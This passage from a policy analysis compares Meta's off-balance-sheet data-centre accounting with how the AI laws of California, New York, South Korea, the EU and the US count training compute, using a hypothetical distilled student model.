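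Meta manages the construction and the property, and will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease runs for four years, with options to extend it to 20. Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves and the property is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference. The agreed amounts start at about $28 billion in total and decline over time.

In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta reports a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion. That includes $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years, the $28 billion guarantee, and the money Meta has put into the venture or still owes it. The total overstates what Meta could lose without getting anything in return, since the rent pays for four years' use of a data centre. Even so, the guarantee is larger than the cost of the project, so it clearly meets the second condition of FAS 167, a share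 of losses that could be significant.

Meta concludes that it doesn't meet the first condition, so it doesn't consolidate the venture. It doesn't control decisions about "remarketing" the campus, which means finding later tenants and selling buildings, and it judges that these decisions most affect the venture's performance.

This view is defensible. While Meta is the tenant, the leases fix the rent, so day-to-day management has little effect on the venture's income. The campus's income after Meta leaves is uncertain, and whoever negotiates with the next tenant can greatly affect it. Meta can choose whether to renew, but so can most tenants, and accountants don't normally treat that choice as control over the landlord.

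However, remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides that. If the campus then sells for a poor price, Meta's guarantee covers much of the shortfall, so the party running the sale has less at stake than Meta. Meta also oversees construction, and a badly built or late data centre would be worth less to any tenant. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, called Meta's claim to lack power debatable, partly because Meta knows how to run AI data centres. The objection about renewal is the most serious, because Meta's choice could determine whether the venture needs another tenant.

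The result might have been different under FIN 46, because a guarantee that covers most declines in the property's value could well have left Meta with most of the expected losses.

Meta keeps the venture off its balance sheet, and two further rules keep most of its own obligations off too. A company records rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and records a guarantee of this kind only if a payment is "probable". The rating agency Moody's (2026) warned that disclosures about AI data centres may therefore be incomplete. According to Fortune (2026), it pointed out that a company can find renewal likely but not reasonably certain, and record neither the rent nor the guarantee. A company that thinks it has a 70 percent chance of renewing, for example, could leave out the later rent because renewal isn't certain enough, and the guarantee because a payment isn't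 likely enough. Yet the company will either renew and owe the rent, or leave and risk owing a payment under the guarantee.

Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee, which it says it probably won't have to pay. Since Meta isn't a bank, no regulator multiplies the guarantee by a conversion factor either. Meta discloses the $45.99 billion in a note to its accounts.

### The price of judgement

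Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment without reservation but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for questions that required especially difficult judgement. EY described the work as "especially challenging", according to *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in the financial magazine IFR. The columnist argues that another auditor could require consolidation for a similar deal without either auditor being wrong.

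The main drawback of a test like FAS 167 is that no figure settles whether a company must consolidate an entity, as *Beyond the hype*, from the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, points out. Two companies with the same exposure can therefore publish very different balance sheets, and an investor who compares them has to read the notes and redo the analysis. The company makes the judgement first and the auditor only tests whether it is defensible, which favours the company in a close case. The columnist also wonders how much influence a large client has over the people who review its conclusions.

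A numerical test is easy to apply but also easy to plan around. Accountants could agree on whether an outsider held 3 percent of an entity, so a bank could arrange for one to hold exactly that much. Judgement makes such planning less reliable, because nobody can be sure in advance that an auditor will agree, but it hasn't deterred companies. The five largest US builders of data centres doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, according to Moody's figures in IFR (2026). More than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets, though much of this is rent on unfinished buildings.

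In April 2026 FASB began a research project on data infrastructure investments (Bloomberg Government, *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments*, 2026), and the project could lead it to revise its rules. Three months later Meta announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso, again with 80/20 ownership, four-year leases and a residual value guarantee.

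## One model under every rule, and the accounting test each resembles

Pretraining the hypothetical student model took 6.0 × 10^25 operations, and reinforcement learning took another 3.5 × 10^25. Training its teacher took 1.2 × 10^26, and the teacher used another 1.0 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, most of which the developer threw away. Comparing the rules on this model also requires South Korea's law, which is already in force.

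### South Korea's rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 32 requires the businesses responsible for the most powerful AI to assess and reduce its risks, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. An AI system is covered only if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced technology, and it threatens broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights, according to 김 (2026) in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*. When the law took effect, the government believed no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

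The draft decree referred to "cumulative computation used for learning", as translated in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. In 2026 the ministry drafted a notice with a counting rule. BSA, a software industry group, quotes the main parts in its response, *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The rule counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", but a developer may leave out computation that "made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to postpone it until a working group had finished reviewing the Act. BSA expects that group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

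The US export rule left out data curation. Including data pre-processing is the opposite choice, and it could put a model over the threshold. Suppose the student's developer ran a model with 7 billion parameters over 500 trillion tokens of web text to pick out the best. That takes 2 × 7 billion × 500 trillion, or 7.0 × 10^24, operations. Added to pretraining and reinforcement learning, it brings the student's total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the threshold even without counting synthetic data.

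The exclusion is harder to apply. A developer could argue that the nine trillion discarded tokens didn't improve the model, and a regulator could reply, as the European Commission does, that the developer needed them to select the rest. The quoted wording also doesn't clearly exclude the teacher's training, which plausibly made a substantial contribution to the student but may not count as "training-related" for it. Because of the word "actual", a developer planning a run would have to guess which parts will count, since nobody knows whether a stage of training improved a model until that stage is over.

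A business that turns an ordinary AI into a covered one through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties. The draft doesn't define the phrase, but Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists examples from the ministry's non-binding guidelines. One is retraining at least a third of the parameters (Eichen's text has "retaining", presumably a misprint). This test counts parameters, unlike the EU's one-third test, which measures training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, even when it lasts an hour, while some other methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small added set, however long they run. The modification must also cause the AI to meet the three conditions, so an hour of fine-tuning on a model far below 10^26 wouldn't make anyone responsible.

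BSA objects that a company that modifies a model would have to do all the documentation despite having the least information about it, while the company that pretrained it would have no duties. BSA wants the modifier's duties limited to the risks of its own changes. That limit is reasonable for documentation of the original training data, which the modifier has never seen, but less convincing for risk assessment, because a modifier can test the finished model without knowing how the other company built it.

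Miscounting would cost little for now. Eichen puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* promises at least a year without fines.

### The student model's results

The table assumes that one developer trained both models and kept the synthetic data private. Its costs are based on a rough 2024 price of $70 million per 10^26 operations.

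| Rule and threshold | What it counts | Student's total | Result | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: 10^26 | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | Unclear | Whether generating synthetic data counts |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 text: 10^26 | The same | The same | Unclear | The same, unless the state adopts a rule |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text: 10^26 | The same | The same | Unclear | The same |
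| South Korea, draft notice: 10^26 | Training-related work that contributed substantially | 9.5 × 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^26 | Unclear | Synthetic data, the teacher's training and the two other conditions |
| EU, systemic risk: 10^25 | Pretraining, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Above | Nothing that changes the result |
| EU, general-purpose models: 10^23 | Operations that update the weights | 7.0 × 10^25 | Above | Nothing that changes the result |
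| US export control 4E091: 10^26 | All training, plus the teacher's work above a 10 percent limit | 9.5 × 10^25, or at least 2.15 × 10^26 | Unclear | Whether the student's own attempts help to fill the 10 percent |
| Executive Order 14110: 10^26 | Undefined ("trained using") | 6.0 × 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^26 | Unclear | Everything after pretraining |
| SB 1047: 10^26 and $100 million | Undefined ("trained using") | 6.0 × 10^25 to 2.25 × 10^26 | Probably not covered | Whether the teacher's training counts |
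| RAISE Act, 2025 text: 10^26 and $100 million, or distillation from a frontier model | Cost of the final training run | 9.5 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | Not covered | Nothing that changes the result |

Only the EU's two tests have thresholds low enough for the student to exceed on every reading. The last two rules leave it out mainly because of cost. Excluding the teacher's training, the student cost at most about $74 million. The teacher cost $84 million, too little for it to count as a frontier model under New York's original text.

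Eight of the ten tests use a threshold of 10^26 operations. If all eight counted only pretraining and reinforcement learning, none would cover the student. If they also counted the generation of all the synthetic data, six would cover it, as far as compute is concerned. If they added the teacher's training instead of the synthetic data, all eight would cover it, because the total of 2.15 × 10^26 operations would be worth about $150 million and would also meet the two cost conditions. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 without changing any counting rule would cover the student under six of the eight.

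That comparison depends on the student's training compute, which the example deliberately puts just below 10^26. It is fairer to compare the choices by how many other models each would affect. Among models of every size whose stages have the same proportions as the student's, a choice between a narrow and a wide count matters only for those that are below the threshold on the narrow count and above it on the wide one.

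| Choice | The choice matters if the narrow total is between |
|---|---|
| Count discarded synthetic data? | 9.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Count the generation of attempts in reinforcement learning? | 7.6 × 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Count reinforcement learning at all? | 6.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Count the teacher's training? | 4.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Count pretraining that another company did? | 4.3 × 10^25 and 10^26 |

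Whether discarded synthetic data counts decides the student's result under several laws, but it would decide the result for few other models. If a law with a threshold of 10^26 allowed the EU's 30 percent margin of error, the true total could be above the threshold for any reported total between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26. That range is much wider than the one in which discarded data matters, so lawmakers who want more predictable results would gain more from a standard way to measure utilisation than from a perfect definition of discarded data. The two widest ranges both concern work done outside the student's own training run or outside the developer's company.

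The last row matters only when companies build on each other's models. In the earlier example, company A releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, company B adds 6 × 10^25, and neither has duties under the narrower reading of SB 53. In the EU, B becomes the provider because it added two-thirds of A's compute. In South Korea, B would also be responsible if its change was substantial and the finished model met the other two conditions.

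### When the Commission can go below the threshold

The EU depends less on the compute total than the other jurisdictions do because Article 51 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

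Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

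Several of these criteria can catch what the count leaves out. A student that learned from a much stronger teacher will do well on benchmarks whether or not anyone counts the teacher's training. The version of the student at a tenth of its size had a total of 9.6 × 10^24 if nine rounds of synthetic data were failed experiments. The Commission couldn't presume that this model has systemic risk, but it could designate it. Designating it on ability alone might be difficult, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, which keep improving. Designating it based on reach would be easier if thousands of businesses used it.

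The route also affects when duties begin. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the nine rounds were part of one batch, the total was 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider should have notified the Commission. In that case, its duties began when the model passed the threshold, and it could also face a fine. So even with designation available, the provider can gain by calling the rounds failures.

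### The accounting test behind each choice

SB 53's developer definition, which on its natural reading counts only the operations a company performs itself, is closest to consolidation by majority vote. An outsider with the records can check either test without judging who benefits. Either test can also leave nobody responsible, as when no shareholder had a majority or when A and B each stayed below 10^26 operations. But the voting test depends on current control of an entity, whereas SB 53's depends on past work, so Company B has no duties even though it completely controls its finished model. A closer counterpart to voting control would be control of the weights, which the Commission considers when it decides who made a modification. The voting test can also be met as a formality, since an outsider could buy all the votes in a conduit for a small sum, but a company can't perform 10^26 operations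 that way.

The EU's one-third test and the export rule's 25 percent test look more like the 3 percent practice. All of them use a number to decide who is responsible, and anyone who knows the number can plan around it. The resemblance is weak for a single company, because bringing in an outsider with 3 percent hardly changed what a bank could lose, whereas a company that stops at 33 percent has changed the model less than one that continues to 60 percent. The resemblance is much stronger when two companies each add just under a third, because the finished model can be the same as if one of them had done all the work. The Commission can also depart from its fraction, which is only indicative, while accountants in practice could not depart from the 3 percent.

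Leaving out the teacher's training resembles leaving a conduit off a bank's balance sheet while the bank collects the fees, because in both cases a company benefits from something it doesn't count. The EU's compromise resembles the capital rule of 2004, which counted 10 percent of a short-term credit line. For the student, the EU counts the 1.0 × 10^25 operations used to generate data but none of the 1.2 × 10^26 used to train the teacher, so it includes about 8 percent of the compute behind the teacher's contribution. The similar percentages are a coincidence, and the EU's share would be 45 percent with ten times as much synthetic data.

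This comparison has a more serious limit. A conduit's loans mostly escaped bank capital requirements, but the hypothetical teacher model's own training compute is above 10^26, so its developer is already a frontier developer in California. The comparison is strongest when the teacher belongs to a company outside the law's reach, or when the developer keeps the teacher private and sells only the student, since California requires a published report only for models that a developer deploys.

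The exemption for public synthetic data resembles sale accounting. Before 2010 a bank could transfer mortgages to a qualifying entity, treat the transfer as a sale and stop reporting them. A developer that publishes its synthetic data can likewise stop counting the operations used to generate it. The exemption is more generous because the developer keeps a perfect copy of the data and the model trained on it, whereas a bank that sold a mortgage no longer had it, even if it kept some of the risk. Regulators applying the logic of a sale would ask what the developer gave up, which is very little if it publishes the data for only a week or under a licence that forbids anyone else to train on it.

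New York's deleted distillation clause worked somewhat like the conversion factors in bank capital rules, because it took account of the teacher model without adding its operations to the student's. In effect, it lowered the cost limit from $100 million to $5 million for a model distilled from a frontier model, which is the same as multiplying the student's cost by 20. But in bank rules the converted amount grows with the size of the off-balance-sheet item, while the clause's effect depended only on whether the teacher was a frontier model. A teacher trained with 10^27 operations had the same effect as one just over the frontier-model threshold.

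A conversion factor for distillation would add a fixed share of the teacher's training compute to the student's total. At 10 percent, the total would rise from 9.5 × 10^25 for the student's own pretraining and reinforcement learning to 1.07 × 10^26. When bank regulators chose 10 percent for credit lines, they had records of past losses and were still misled by them. Nobody has comparable measurements of how much ability a student gets from its teacher.

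South Korea's draft has more in common with FAS 167, the US consolidation standard under which a company judges whether its possible losses or gains could be "significant". The Korean compute count depends on whether a contribution is "substantial". Such words make planning hard, but the company is the first to interpret them. In the US, an auditor then tests the company's interpretation, though the passages of the Korean draft that BSA quotes provide no equivalent.

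The Commission's power of designation is the nearest thing in AI law to the Basel Committee's guidelines on step-in risk, the risk that a bank will rescue an entity it has no duty to support. Both let officials look past a formal total, guided by a list of criteria. The main difference is that a bank has to examine its own unconsolidated entities and report what it finds, while a provider below 10^25 doesn't have to nominate itself for designation, so the Commission or its scientific panel must find the model. But designation brings the full set of duties, whereas the Basel guidelines add no fixed charge and leave the bank to propose a response.

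### Where the comparison breaks down

Training compute consists of operations that a chip has already performed, so it can't cause later losses the way the banks' uncounted assets did. A mortgage in a conduit could lose value long after a bank had stopped counting it, and the guarantee then brought the loss back to the bank. A model can also do harm later, but the harm depends on its abilities and on how people use it, and leaving operations out of a total doesn't increase the harm. In accounting terms, training compute is more like the original cost of a factory, which a company can record exactly without knowing what the factory can now produce. Compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities each year as better algorithms get more from the same number of operations.

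One pretraining run can also properly count towards both a chat model and a coding model, because both have the abilities it produced. Under consolidation accounting, an asset is meant to appear on only one company's books, so a loan that appears on two balance sheets is usually a mistake. Capital rules are a better guide here, since two banks that support the same conduit each hold capital against their own commitment.

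Capital requirements also rise steadily with the amount counted. Under the 8 percent rule, a bank of any size saved $80 million of capital by moving $1 billion of ordinary loans off its books. Most AI duties, by contrast, start all at once at the threshold. A developer at 3 × 10^26 operations gains nothing by hiding 10^25 of them, while the student's developer may avoid having to publish a report by doing so. Only developers near a threshold therefore have a reason like the banks' to shift compute, which makes gaming less common than it was among banks and concentrates it in the cases where the counting rules are least clear.

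Compute is harder to police than conduits were because it has no audited accounts. Banks kept conduits off their balance sheets, but rating agencies published reports on them, and researchers could later work out which bank had guaranteed which commercial paper. Meta disclosed its $45.99 billion exposure to its data centre venture in a note to its accounts. Outsiders have no similar record showing whether a particular Claude model learned from a larger one, or how many operations that took.

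### Proposals for compute accounts

In 2022, before any of these thresholds existed, CSET proposed compute accounting principles modelled on GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles that US companies follow. A company that uses several banks can still combine all its income and spending in one standard set of books, and CSET wanted the same for computing bought from several cloud providers. It called on standards bodies, including NIST in the United States and the international organisations ISO and IEEE, to develop the standards. It also noted that many existing tools estimate compute instead of measuring it, and that developers who publish training figures usually leave out earlier runs.

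CSET intended its standards for several uses, including budgeting, carbon emissions, fair access to computing and risk. They would help with the bookkeeping part of the problem. If two cloud providers reported the student's reinforcement learning in the same format and measured utilisation the same way, the developer could no longer choose a convenient assumption. But CSET didn't propose a counterpart to GAAP's consolidation rules, so even perfect records of every chip would not settle whether the teacher's training belongs in the student's total.

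Casper and colleagues went further in 2025, proposing seven principles meant to reduce gaming, avoid penalising safety work and give consistent results across companies and jurisdictions. The last two aims conflict, because policing an exemption for safety work requires judgement, which makes consistent results less likely.

The widest count is in *Compute Thresholds*, a proposal for international rules on dangerous training runs. It would include all computation in a run's "causal history" back to September 2021, including base models. In accounting, this would be like consolidating every entity a company has ever dealt with. The student's total would be at least 2.25 × 10^26 operations. Read literally, the rule would also count the operations that other companies' chatbots used to write text now on the web, which no developer could trace. The proposal does show what fully closing the distillation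 loophole would require, and why every legislature has stopped well short of it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan come closest to rejecting compute thresholds altogether, although their alternative, regulating the developer as a whole, also has a precedent in finance. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* keeps the thresholds, but only as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. This is another difference from banking, where the count determines how much capital a bank holds to absorb losses. If a threshold only selects models for testing, wrongly including the student model gives its developer some extra tests and paperwork, while wrongly excluding it may mean that no regulator examines it. A regulator using compute this way can therefore count broadly.
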